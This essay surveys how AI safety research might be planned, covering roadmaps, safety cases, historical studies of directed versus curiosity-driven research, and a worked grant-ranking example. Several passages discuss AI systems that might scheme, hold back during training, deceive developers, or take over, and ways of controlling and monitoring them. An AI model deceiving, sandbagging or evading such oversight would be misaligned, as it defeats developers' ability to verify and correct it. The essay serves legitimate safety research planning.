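Some AI researchers have written plans that look like roadmaps. In 2024 Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published a checklist of what a leading developer would have to do. It was his own view, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

Bowman divided the work into three chapters according to what AI systems can do. In the first, they cannot yet replace people in all the jobs that can be done remotely. In the second, they are starting to do so and also do much of the safety research. In the third, they are far better than people at most things. He listed 19 goals for the first chapter, six for the second and none for the third. He thought that by the third chapter a developer would already have succeeded or failed, and should be helping to move the big decisions to institutions with more democratic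 legitimacy.

Bowman often works backward in the first two chapters. Anthropic planned to write safety cases once its models came close to human-level autonomy, so he wanted the company to keep a few detailed best-guess safety cases on file, update them often, and judge research by how likely it was to contribute to one of them. He also wanted people doing basic science to look for gaps in these cases that a small project could fill. UK AISI used the same method for its agenda, but Bowman proposed it for a company that would have to use the results.

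The checklist as a whole much less clearly works back from an end state. Bowman wants developers to have "fully, perfectly" solved the main problems of alignment before the end of the second chapter, or an almost equally hard problem such as making systems that reliably accept correction. One commenter objected that he named no specific research that might achieve this and did not describe the final situation well enough for anyone to judge whether it was acceptable. Without such a description, it is hard to check whether the 25 goals are sufficient. Some of the goals also come from Anthropic's position. For example, Bowman put staying close to the most advanced developers near the top because he thought the company could do little for safety otherwise.

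The same commenter thought one item was scheduled too late. Bowman put protection against the most capable state hackers in the second chapter, to be ready before AI became broadly superhuman. The commenter wanted it as soon as AI could make AI research more than five times as productive, because a stolen model would already give the thief an enormous advantage. They agreed on the requirement but not on its deadline, a disagreement that a list of gaps without dates would not have revealed.

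The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, a very rough draft from 2026, has a definite state to work back from. In its scenario, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and plans to reach a point where it can safely hand over the management of AI development to AI systems. To manage it well, those systems must be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors even more so.

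The plan works backward from the point where the company hands the remaining safety work to AI systems. Those systems must be capable enough to do the work, so the company should keep advancing its AI until they are, then pause and spend most of its lead on making them trustworthy. Before the pause, it has to prevent disasters and get as much useful safety work as possible out of systems that might be scheming. Before that comes a preparation period, which lasts until AI has roughly tripled the amount of work that goes into AI research.

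Their roadmap uses thresholds instead of dates and includes conditions for changing course. The company could pause earlier if it had an unusually large lead. It might also pause earlier if it could not control its systems all the way up to the planned level, but with a lead this short, the writers think it is probably safer to accept some risk of losing control and save the time for preparing the handoff. If alignment looks too hard, the company might instead let a rival overtake it and put all its resources into safety research that others could use. Few chip or energy plans specify in advance what would make their writers abandon the main route.

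The handoff is only an intermediate state. The draft sketches several possible outcomes after it, including shared alignment methods, regulation, and outpacing or sabotaging every competitor, but leaves most of that strategy to the AI systems. The draft also describes the plan as making the best of limited time, and says its most likely outcome may be that misaligned AI takes over. The plan doesn't meet Robinson's standard of a desirable future with a path leading to it, and a developer could follow all of it without ever being able to establish the top claim of a safety case.

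### What carries over to a safety argument

A safety case could use the chipmakers' colours with little change. A premise would be white if adequate evidence exists, yellow if people know how to get the evidence but haven't done so, and red if no method for getting it exists. In UK AISI's debate sketch, the guarantee that a model is not holding back would be red, and much of the engineering evidence about deployment would probably be yellow. Many safety case diagrams already leave boxes empty, but they don't show whether the missing evidence requires an existing test or a new one.

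It would also help to separate red premises into two kinds. If researchers expect to find a way to prove a red premise eventually, it is a good candidate for funding. If they think it may never be provable, they should look for an argument that doesn't need it, much as chip designers turned to several cores when they could not make one core faster.

The links between tables are also worth copying. When the central committee moved a main target by a year, the targets that depended on it moved as well unless a working group intervened. Someone who maintains a safety case could link confidence levels in the same way, so that a premise turns from white to yellow when the evidence for it weakens. The clock projections show why a claim should not look more secure than the least secure premise it needs.

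Safety arguments can easily adopt scheduled revision, and they probably need it more often than every two years. ARIA published its revised thesis more than two years after the original, and by then general AI models had overtaken part of the plan. This pace suggests supplementing the schedule with triggers, such as a capability threshold or a failed experiment, that require people to reopen a particular premise. The 2026 roadmap already includes conditions like this.

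Deciding who should assign the colours is harder. Chipmakers, suppliers and academics assigned them together, and suppliers had little reason to pretend a problem was solved when they would soon have to deliver the solution. A developer that grades its own safety case has an incentive to call a red premise yellow. Bowman's checklist includes an internal team to challenge Anthropic's safety claims and a board to rule on them. He considered trusted outside organisations the most urgent need that Anthropic could not meet itself.

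Chipmakers also had a way to tell whether they had met a target. The ITRS counted a technology as in production once two companies were each making 10,000 parts a month with it. No comparable event shows that a model will not deceive its developers in a situation nobody has tested. Researchers can count how often it deceives them in tests, but the tests change, and so does the model's ability to recognise them. A trend in these results could break as suddenly as the trend in clock speed did, and developers might not notice, whereas an overheating chip is obvious.

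AI safety also mostly lacks an agreed goal. Every chipmaker wanted cheaper and smaller transistors, and each gained when suppliers prepared for the same date. AI developers disagree about which risks are serious and what would count as enough safety, and a company that waits for a shared target may lose customers to one that doesn't. There are also only a handful of leading AI developers, which makes the field more like the chip industry of 2016, when the joint roadmap ended, than the industry that started the roadmap. A shared list of red premises would require less of developers than a shared timetable, because they can agree that nobody knows how to show something without revealing when they plan to need it.

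## What past studies found about directed and undirected research

Energy planners and chipmakers started from a goal, as does anyone who works backward from a safety case. Defenders of curiosity-driven research, such as Richard Ngo in the dispute over interpretability, think the most important discoveries often come from people who aren't pursuing a practical use. American officials had much the same argument in the 1960s. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science, each paid for a study that traced successful technologies back to the research behind them. One study found that undirected science had contributed almost nothing, while the other found that most of the important research had no practical mission.

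### Twenty weapons systems

Raymond Isenson directed the Defense Department's study and wrote its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a howitzer, a torpedo and a transport plane. In each, they looked for science or technology that its predecessor lacked. They traced each advance to whoever had the idea first by asking the engineers who had used it where they had learned of it, then asking that source the same question, and so on.

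The teams counted what Isenson called events, in which someone has a new idea and does enough work to test it. They documented 710, which Isenson thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search might have found. They classified 91% as technology and 9% as science.

Isenson called research undirected if it starts when a scientist observes a phenomenon and ends with a report to other scientists, and directed if it starts with a problem and ends with a report to whoever had the problem. The experiments in between can be identical. In 98% of the scientific events, the researchers were responding to a recognised practical problem, which leaves only one or two undirected scientific events among all 710 events.

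The Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research of this kind between 1945 and 1963, while other American funders spent $5 billion to $6 billion. The department paid directly for 85% of the events, and defence companies paid for another 9%. If useful ideas had come in proportion to spending, the other funders would have paid for at least a third. This suggests that people with unusual needs mostly have to fund the research themselves, although ARIA had the opposite experience when commercial developers produced models that could write proofs. These figures are weaker evidence against undirected research, because many of the other funders also had practical aims.

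Some directed research addressed problems that engineers had not foreseen when development began. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, engineers recognised some 20% to 30% of their needs for new knowledge only while they were developing a system, and up to 75% in the case of the second Minuteman. In at least three projects, including the C-141 transport plane, development began after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but Isenson's teams found that it did not. People listing the gaps in a safety case could make the same mistake, since these engineers overlooked gaps despite having a clear specification and long experience with similar machines.

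Isenson was most enthusiastic about programmes that had a definite target but left researchers free to choose how to reach it. A favourite example was the Navaho, a long-range missile that never entered service. Nobody knew which guidance system or engine would work, so the researchers explored several. Their work on navigation, onboard computers and liquid-fuelled rockets was later used in other missiles, aircraft and nuclear submarines. Isenson recommended designing advanced prototypes partly to give research a focus, preferably without committing to produce them. A safety case sketch for a hypothetical system could give safety research a similar focus. However, the Navaho is only one case, and people remember it because its parts proved useful.

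Isenson also examined a sample of scientific contributions that came from outside the group of recognised experts. The researchers' colleagues had usually known about the approach and thought it was wrong, so the researchers had to leave the group and find new funding. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent funders. A field in which everyone had settled on one safety argument would need them too.

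### Why the NSF reached the opposite answer

The NSF commissioned its study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago, which published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. It covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, ceramic magnets called ferrites, and matrix isolation, which lets chemists study short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. The institute identified about 340 important events in their history and classified roughly 70% as non-mission research, which scientists do for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its application. Another 20% were mission-oriented research, and 10% were development.

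The birth control pill required both steroid chemistry and an understanding of how hormones control reproduction, and much of that knowledge came from people who were not trying to design a contraceptive.

The largest reason for the disagreement is how far back each study went. TRACES followed its innovations back about fifty years, and sometimes further, and found that non-mission events were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight generally stopped at 1945, or at 1935 for science. Development of the Bullpup, one of the missiles Hindsight studied, began in 1954, so even the 1935 limit was only 19 years earlier and excluded the entire peak. The main contract for the C-141 dates from 1961, 26 years after that limit, so part of the peak was included.

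Isenson's own figures suggest that much of the science behind the technology lay beyond the limit. Fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science done since 1935. The rest applied much older theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. Engineers relied constantly on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but these did not count as events. Isenson also doubted that people could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics, however much they wanted a smaller amplifier.

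A longer search is also biased toward undirected science. The further back researchers look, the more of it they find, because almost every machine depends on Newton's work. This does little to help a funder choose between two projects.

The studies also classified research differently. TRACES classified it by motive, so a chemist who made a new magnetic material out of curiosity would be doing non-mission research. Hindsight's teams would probably have classified the same work as technology, because their scheme put the development of new materials in that category.

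Hindsight also gave every event equal weight. Isenson defended this by arguing that a transistor is of little use in a missile's computer if the other components are large and leaky. That is a fair argument about one missile, but the transistor changed thousands of other machines, unlike a better way of welding aluminium for a howitzer. Isenson acknowledged that an event with many uses must be worth more than an event with one.

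Both studies started from successes, so neither could count the directed projects that failed or the curiosity-driven research that produced nothing useful. TRACES also covered only five cases. The type of product may matter too, since a fairly new one like the video recorder may draw more on recent science than a new model of howitzer does.

Decades later, Lyons, Chait and Long repeated the exercise in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (2006), with 134 events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They write that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory and found important events all along the way, but didn't because they wanted to know what had made the tank better than its predecessor. They therefore warn readers not to conclude from their count that basic research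 is unimportant.

Lyons and colleagues also reject Isenson's view that science mainly helps engineers by explaining phenomena they already use. They think basic research directly supplies the foundations of new weapons, usually long before anyone starts developing them. They may be right, but we can't tell from their count, because it leaves out most of the earlier work. They rely instead on examples such as an armour-piercing tank round, which grew out of basic research on explosives, composites and how projectiles penetrate armour, though even that research was done with a problem in mind.

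Each study's findings suited its sponsor. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight in advance. The Defense Department also had a stake in Hindsight's findings, because Congress had been asking what the department got for its research money. Lyons and colleagues think the study looks like a justification of the department's methods.

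### Medical research

The American physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps approached the question more systematically in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked clinicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, which included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of more than a hundred consultants, they selected 529 key articles that had made these advances possible.

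In 41% of the articles, the researchers had shown no interest in a medical problem, while 62% reported basic research, by which Comroe and Dripps meant research into how something works, whatever the reason for doing it. The second figure is higher largely because many scientists were looking for basic mechanisms with a disease in mind. Labeling every article either "curious" or "practical" would have missed this group.

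The result depends on which articles the experts considered key. In 2003 Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the study for advances in newborn care, but chose the articles by following citations backward. They classified between 2% and 21% of the research as basic, and concluded that the original method was not reliable enough to repeat. But following citations for a few steps is also biased, because authors rarely cite the old discoveries that everyone in their field takes for granted.

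Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided some of these problems in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) by working forward. They started with more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007, including unsuccessful ones, and looked for patents connected with them. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, while about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. NIH research was therefore connected to patents mostly through published work that other people used.

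Li and colleagues found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how likely a patent was to cite their results. Their study is probably more useful to a funder than the three earlier ones because it didn't start from successes. However, a patent may cite an article that contributed little to the invention, and most patents have little value. The NIH also exists to improve health, so even its basic grants went to research that reviewers could connect with medicine. The result suggests that basic research in a practical field can be about as useful as applied research there, but it doesn't extend to basic research in general.

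### What the same money might have bought

None of these four studies can show what the same money would have achieved under a different method. Suppose directed research costs $95 million and produces 90 useful results, while undirected research costs $5 million and produces ten. Directed research accounts for 90% of the results, but undirected research produces about twice as many per dollar. Even the results per dollar would not show where to spend the next million dollars, because the undirected scientists may already have pursued their best ideas.

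Isenson nevertheless suggested, as one possible conclusion, that a budget for mathematics and physical science should be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology. The suggestion follows from the share of events and their typical cost. The study was supposed to find out whether the department had been buying roughly the right mix, but this reasoning assumes that it had.

Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso came closer to a fair comparison in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports biologists for years at a time and lets them change direction. Azoulay and colleagues compared these biologists with similarly accomplished scientists whose NIH grants were shorter and tied to particular projects. The Hughes scientists wrote many more highly cited papers, and also more papers that did worse than their earlier work. This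 favours giving good researchers time and freedom, but the Hughes funding was also more generous, and citation counts don't show whether anyone used the research.

### Robots in a maze

Unlike the history of research in the 1950s, which can't be repeated with a different budget, a computer search can be rerun as often as necessary. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In each generation, the computer kept the more successful networks and made slightly altered copies of them. Lehman and Stanley compared two definitions of success.

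In the first version, a network scored well if its robot finished close to the exit. In the second, it scored well if its robot finished somewhere new, regardless of where the exit was. Lehman and Stanley measured newness as the average distance from the robot's finishing point to the nearest points where other robots had finished.

Both methods solved an easier maze in all 40 runs, but searching for novelty needed about 18,000 trials on average, while searching by distance needed about 56,000. In the harder maze, where dead ends ran close to the exit, searching for novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and searching by distance in only three. Choosing networks at random succeeded in four, so scoring them by distance did not help in this maze.

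This happened because the only route to the exit first led away from it. Robots that started along it scored worse than robots stuck in a dead end, so the computer discarded them. Stanley and Lehman later argued in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that ambitious goals in science and business often pose the same problem, and that people do better by collecting interesting stepping stones.

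The experiment is good evidence against following a misleading score, but working backward from a goal is a different procedure. The distance search used no information about the walls. Someone with a map could start at the exit and trace the passages back to the robot. They would then send the robot away from the exit if the route required it. Similarly, someone who breaks down a safety claim can support work on learning theory that doesn't improve any current safety score.

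A decomposition is a guess about which steps lead to the goal. If it relies on a step that turns out to be impossible, the work will fail even though every step seemed to follow from the goal. The maze experiments don't measure how often that happens. They apply more directly to a team that spends months improving a metric, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with reconstruction error.

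Searching for novelty also had advantages in the maze that it would lack in research. Each trial took little computation, and a successful run on the harder maze took about 35,000 trials. The maze's outer walls limited how many new places there were to explore, whereas a research field has no such boundary. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outside of a maze so that robots could wander off, searching for novelty succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and searching by distance to the exit succeeded in 2. The computer could also check whether a robot had reached the exit, but researchers have no simple way to tell whether they have reached their goal.

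### Basic research with a use in mind

The medical studies suggest that the choice between curiosity and usefulness arises partly from how research is labelled. Donald Stokes, a political scientist, made this argument at length in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). American science policy had long placed research on a line from pure to applied, so more of one meant less of the other. Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions.

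| | No particular use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| Does not seek it | Careful description, such as a guide to birds | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

Pasteur wanted to understand what microbes do, and also wanted to stop drinks from spoiling and people from falling ill. Stokes called this use-inspired basic research and thought governments should support more of it.

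Hindsight contains some of the best evidence for Pasteur's quadrant. Four groups of scientific events mattered to an unusually large number of weapons: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were, in Isenson's words, "acutely aware of the detailed problems confronting design engineers". Isenson, writing decades before Stokes, classified the research as directed, though much of it could also fit Stokes's category.

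### A future safety case as the use

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, an online essay from late 2024, applies Stokes's idea to AI, starting with a comparison to nuclear power. American regulators require designers of a new reactor to show that serious core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years, and they publish detailed guidance on acceptable methods and assumptions. Designers can meet this requirement because they understand nuclear physics. The essay argues that making a safety case for a very powerful AI system today would be like estimating a reactor's risk without that physics.

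They therefore want a future safety case to inspire basic research, while leaving scientists free to choose the path. The safety case would be a "boundary object", something that different groups can work on together although each sees it differently. The essay's example comes from the historian Peter Galison's account of radio work in the Second World War. Physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electromagnetic theory, and engineers saw it as a design problem about inputs and outputs. The physicists gave the engineers new tools for designing circuits, and learned from them a way of thinking about inputs and outputs that later influenced quantum physics.

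For AI, the essay divides the work among three groups:

- Applied scientists design the tests and assemble the safety case from whatever theory already exists. They also advise policy makers on what evidence to require from developers.
- Basic scientists look for the principles that would justify those tests. They use the safety case to find gaps in knowledge, but follow the traditions of their own fields in trying to fill them.
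- Policy makers turn the resulting standards into law, and regulators have to understand the argument well enough to enforce them.

Suppose a safety case relies on a probe that detects deception inside a model. An applied scientist would measure how often the probe works, while a basic scientist might ask why deception leaves a detectable trace and in what kind of model the trace would disappear. With that answer, the applied scientist would know when to stop trusting the probe, and a regulator could better decide when to demand a new test.

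The writers expect some fields to need help before they can take part. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is about safety, but applied scientists find its relevance hard to see, so it needs people who can explain it to them. Computational mechanics, which came out of physics, had no obvious connection with AI safety until people showed that it could help with interpretability. The writers want scouts to look for other such fields and introduce their researchers to safety cases, partly because newcomers who don't understand the risks might accidentally make AI more capable.

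The essay's history is less convincing than its plan. The essay attributes Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism to the need for better transmission cables. Maxwell did work on electrical standards for the telegraph industry, but his theory came more from trying to express Michael Faraday's ideas about fields mathematically. The essay also draws its examples from successes, as TRACES did.

### Does this avoid the choice?

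A single researcher can try to understand how training shapes a model's goals and also hope that the answer will support a safety case. That researcher usually doesn't have to decide whether the work is basic or applied.

Suppose a funder can pay for either a study of how concepts form inside a model or a proof about when debate is stable. Both seek fundamental understanding, and both could support a future safety case. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* offers no way to rank them, because it leaves the details of the safety case for later. If all research that improves our understanding of AI qualifies, the safety case excludes almost nothing, and the funder is back to judging which curious people to trust. To exclude any research, somebody has to say which premises matter, and that requires breaking the safety claim down into its premises.

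The writers seem to accept this. They planned to take safety case sketches, identify the gaps in fundamental knowledge, and treat those gaps as open problems in basic science. This is backward chaining until the last step, where researchers get a question instead of a task, which lets them discover that the question was wrong. The writers also welcome work that drifts into "blue sky" research, but do not suggest when a funder should give up on it.

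The essay's call for more contact between basic scientists and the people who use their results is better supported. Hindsight's teams found that 79% of the transfers of ideas for design work happened through informal personal contact. For scientific research, 45% happened that way, 53% through published reports, and 2% through formal conferences. However, the participants in Isenson's study mostly worked for the same customer, and Galison's physicists and engineers were working on a war effort. A commenter on the essay asked whether safe advanced AI would also need large-scale, coordinated science of that kind. One of the writers published another essay in response, but the question remains open.

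Time is a harder problem, because Hindsight's directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, and some of the undirected research took twenty or more. AI may shorten both delays. If it doesn't, a funder who expects dangerous systems within a few years has good reason to prefer questions whose answers someone is already waiting for.

The promised list of basic problems does not seem to have appeared under the essay's name. The closest match is UK AISI's agenda, which came out about half a year later and turned a sketch into questions for specialists in other fields. The complexity theorists who repaired the debate theorem are an example of the exchange hoped for in the essay, but they had a precise statement to correct and did not need to explore. Resolution's plan to fund learning theory whether or not debate works leaves more room to explore. The plan is too new to have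 shown whether scientists who start from a safety case and follow their own questions find evidence for one of its premises.

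## One small research portfolio ranked by each method

The historical studies could not compare two methods on the same choice, so this section does so with an invented example. The example makes it easier to see where the methods disagree and why, but its numbers are not evidence about real research.

Suppose a safety argument has three premises, which come from UK AISI's debate sketch:

- A: the debate game rewards correct answers.
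- B: training taught the systems to play it well.
- C: the systems' behaviour holds up in deployment.

A funder can afford one grant. The probabilities here are invented, and the premises are independent, so learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others.

| Premise | Probability now | Probability after a grant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 |

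The top claim needs all three premises, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06.

These grants have to make a premise more likely to be true, for example by paying for a better training method. If a grant only tested premise B, a good result might raise the funder's estimate of its probability from 0.2 to 0.35, but a bad result would have to lower it, so the expected estimate would still be 0.2.

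### The least likely premise

Reliability engineers have a similar problem when they decide which part of a machine to improve. They use a measure called Birnbaum importance, which is the change in the probability that the whole machine works per unit change in the reliability of one part. *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2017) defines it as the probability that the machine works if the part works, minus the probability that it works if the part has failed. The two definitions agree when the parts are independent.

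In this argument, the top claim loses its support if any premise is false, so a premise's importance is the product of the other two premises' probabilities. Multiplying that importance by the amount a grant raises the premise's probability gives the increase in the top claim's probability.

| Premise | Birnbaum importance | Progress from a grant | Gain in the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
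| B | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.024 |

The funder should choose B, even though its grant makes the least progress. Work on one claim helps only if the other two are true, and the chance of that is 10% for work on A and 30% for work on B. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) gives the example of a machine with three parts that must all work, where the least reliable part is likewise the most important.

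The least likely premise doesn't always deserve the money. If the grant for B raised its probability by only 0.05, the gain would be 0.015, and A would be the better choice. The chipmakers' colours don't show how much progress a grant would buy.

Dividing each premise's probability after the grant by its probability before the grant gives the same ranking more quickly. The ratios are 1.5 for A, 1.75 for B and 1.4 for C. The ranking is fragile because B would only tie with A if the grant raised B to 0.30 instead of 0.35, and few experts could reliably tell those two outcomes apart in advance.

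*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar calculation for part of an argument about hacking. The claim is that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. One doubt is that such attacks might go unnoticed for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. With illustrative numbers, overcoming the doubt about detection raises confidence in the claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while overcoming the doubt about managers raises it only to 0.20.

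### What a panel of raters would choose

Now suppose the funder asks experts to rate the importance of each premise. The argument needs all three, so the experts could reasonably give each the top rating. Multiplying these equal ratings by progress puts A first with 0.30, C second with 0.20, and B, the best grant, last with 0.15.

The ITN method avoids this mistake if the funder measures importance at the margin, meaning how much further progress on each premise would now raise the top claim's probability. Making B certain would raise that probability from 0.06 to 0.30, a gain of 0.24. Making A certain would raise it only to 0.10, a gain of 0.04. By this measure, B is six times as important as A.

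The grant for A closes three quarters of the gap between A's current probability and certainty, while the grant for B closes less than a fifth of B's gap. Multiplying these fractions by importance gives 0.030 for A and 0.045 for B, as before. Neglectedness doesn't need a separate score because the grants cost the same and the estimates of progress already account for existing work.

So ITN and working backward agree here, as long as the person scoring importance knows how the premises fit together and how likely the other premises are to be true. A sketch shows how the premises fit together, but somebody still has to estimate the probabilities.

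### Grants that increase each other's value

If the funder could afford all three grants, the top claim would rise to 0.9 × 0.35 × 0.7 ≈ 0.22. That gain of 0.16 is well above 0.099, the sum of the three separate gains. Engineers call parts complements when each becomes more important if the other works, and Eryilmaz and colleagues describe a measure of this called joint reliability importance. For example, funding B first raises the gain from funding A from 0.03 to 0.0525.

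This can mislead funders who make decisions separately. Suppose each of three funders will pay for a grant only if it raises confidence in the top claim by at least 0.05. No grant meets that threshold alone, so all three funders decline, even though funding all the grants would raise confidence by an average of more than 0.05 per grant. The funders could avoid this by sharing their plans or letting one fund coordinate the work.

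Even with all three grants, the argument is far too weak to justify releasing a dangerous system. For the top claim to be 95% likely, three equally likely premises would each have to be about 98% likely. Barrett and colleagues find that each of the seven parts of their safety case fragment would have to be about 99.3% likely, which they expect to be extremely difficult to achieve. The fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

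### A premise that nobody listed

Suppose the argument also depends on a premise D that everyone has overlooked, perhaps one like the debate sketch's fourth main premise, that being right most of the time is enough. If D has a probability of 0.3, the top claim's real probability is 0.018, not 0.06, and the grant for B raises it by only 0.0135.

The funder could instead pay people to explore without assigning them a premise. If they find D, they can raise it to 0.8, which increases the top claim by 0.03. Exploration is therefore better when its chance of finding D is above 0.0135/0.03, or 45%.

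That threshold rests on two assumptions that favor exploration. First, it assumes that one grant pays for both finding D and fixing it. If fixing D took a second grant, a funder with two grants should give them to A and B unless the search was about 95% certain to succeed. Second, it assumes that D exists. A real funder would not know this, and if nothing is missing, the search gains nothing while the grant for B gains the full 0.045. Even a search certain to find any gap like D would be worth funding only if the chance that one existed was above 73%.

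But the listed premises in this example are weak, so much useful work remains on them. If they were already 95% likely to be true together, making them certain could gain at most 0.05, while finding and fixing D would gain 0.475. A perfect search would then be worthwhile even if the chance of such a gap were only about 10%. Searching for missing premises becomes more valuable as the known gaps close, though a developer may feel the least need for it then.

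A funder who judged projects by the developer's stated confidence would undervalue this work. Discovering D lowers the stated probability from 0.06 to 0.018 before anyone fixes it. Barrett and colleagues note the same problem with multiplying probabilities, which tends to make a more thorough argument look weaker simply because it contains more claims. The lower figure is still useful because it might stop a developer from releasing an unsafe system, but counting only gains in the top claim's probability omits this benefit.

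There is some evidence that exploration helps in ordinary science. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, estimates by simulation that the labs would have produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations without exploration. However, those labs were learning which ideas were productive. Finding a hole in an argument is a different task, and citations are a poor measure of success at it.

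### A second argument for the same claim

Without D, the three premises support the top claim with probability 0.06. Suppose a second, independent argument for the same claim, perhaps based on monitoring, holds with probability 0.1. Either argument would be enough, so the claim lacks support only if both fail. The probability that at least one holds is 1 − (0.94 × 0.9) = 0.154.

If a grant raises the second argument's probability to 0.2, the total becomes 0.248, a gain of 0.094, which is more than twice the gain from improving any single premise. Improving the second argument helps whenever the debate argument fails, which has a probability of 94%, whereas improving B helps only if A and C are both true.

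The gain depends on how much the grant raises the second argument's probability. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles it, while none of the other grants doubles the probability of a premise. If the increase were less than about 0.043, B would be better. The grant's advantage would also shrink as the debate argument improved, because two arguments for the same claim are substitutes, and each matters less when the other works.

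Whether the arguments are independent matters even more. Suppose both require B, which is plausible if both rely on a system that did not hold back during training. Let the second argument consist of B and one other premise with a probability of 0.5, so that its overall probability is still 0.1. The chance that at least one argument holds is now 0.13. Making the second argument's other premise certain would raise that argument's probability to 0.2 and the chance that at least one argument holds by 0.07. The original grant for B would raise that chance by 0.0975 because it would strengthen both arguments, so the funder should go back to funding B.

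Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this problem for safety-critical software. Their model combined an argument from testing with a proof that the program met its specification. In one reasonably plausible case, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they warned against assuming that two arguments with 90% confidence each give 99% together, because if the specification is wrong, the standard testers use to judge the program's output may be wrong too.

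Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful second argument can reduce confidence. This could happen if an oversimplified, and therefore wrong, specification makes a program easier to verify. A successful proof would then be some evidence that the specification is wrong, and would cast doubt on the tests as well. They take no position on whether this happens when experts assess real systems.

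### Correlations and bad estimates

The same kind of dependence can affect premises within one argument. If the funder knows the three original probabilities but not how the premises are related, the top claim could have any probability from 0 to 0.2. It would be 0.2 if A and C were true whenever B was. In that case the grants for A and C would add nothing, and the grant for B would add 0.15. The probability would be 0 if the three premises were never true together, and all three grants might not change that.

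The estimates may also be poor. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. For nine of them, it found examples that gave implausible results. Only two came with any empirical assessment, and most proposals relied on a single worked example with a reasonable-looking answer. The portfolio here is also a single worked example, so a funder should not rely on the third decimal place of its results.

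Barrett and colleagues tried using AI models in place of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but if the models share a mistaken assumption, their estimates will repeat the error.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) instead grades evidence in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. It rates the tests as moderate support for the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the forms of situational awareness being measured, but as only weak support for the broader claim that the models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

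A funder may be able to identify the weakest premise from grades like these, but can't use them to decide whether a small improvement to that premise is worth more than a large improvement to another, which was the choice between B and A. When the estimates are that rough, the funder could try several plausible sets of numbers and see whether the same grant ranks first each time.

### Which premise to test first

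Before paying to improve a premise, a funder may want to find out whether it is true. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with whatever part of a project is most informative per unit of time. He warns against starting with the easiest part, because the hard part may then fail and make the finished work useless. Starting with the hardest part can also be a mistake if it takes a long time.

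Suppose A and B each take one year to test, C takes two, and work stops at the first failure. In the order B, A, C, researchers always test B, test A only if B passes (a 20% chance), and test C only if both pass (a 12% chance). The average time is 1 + (0.2 × 1) + (0.12 × 2) = 1.44 years. The order C, A, B takes 2 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) = 2.8 years on average, almost twice as long.

The best order runs the tests by time divided by chance of failure, smallest first. B scores 1.25, A scores 2.5 and C scores 4. The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring tests, X and Y, which take times *x* and *y* and pass with probabilities *p* and *q*. Doing X first takes *x* + *py* on average, and doing Y first takes *y* + *qx*, so X should go first if *x*/(1 − *p*) is smaller than *y*/(1 − *q*). According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), several researchers discovered this rule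 independently in the 1960s.

Choosing B as the first test depends much less on the exact probabilities than choosing B for the grant does. B should go first as long as it is more likely to fail than A and more than half as likely to fail as C. A funder can be fairly confident of both without knowing whether B's probability is 0.1 or 0.3. When the probabilities are less certain, *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) gives a way to choose an order whose worst-case average cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

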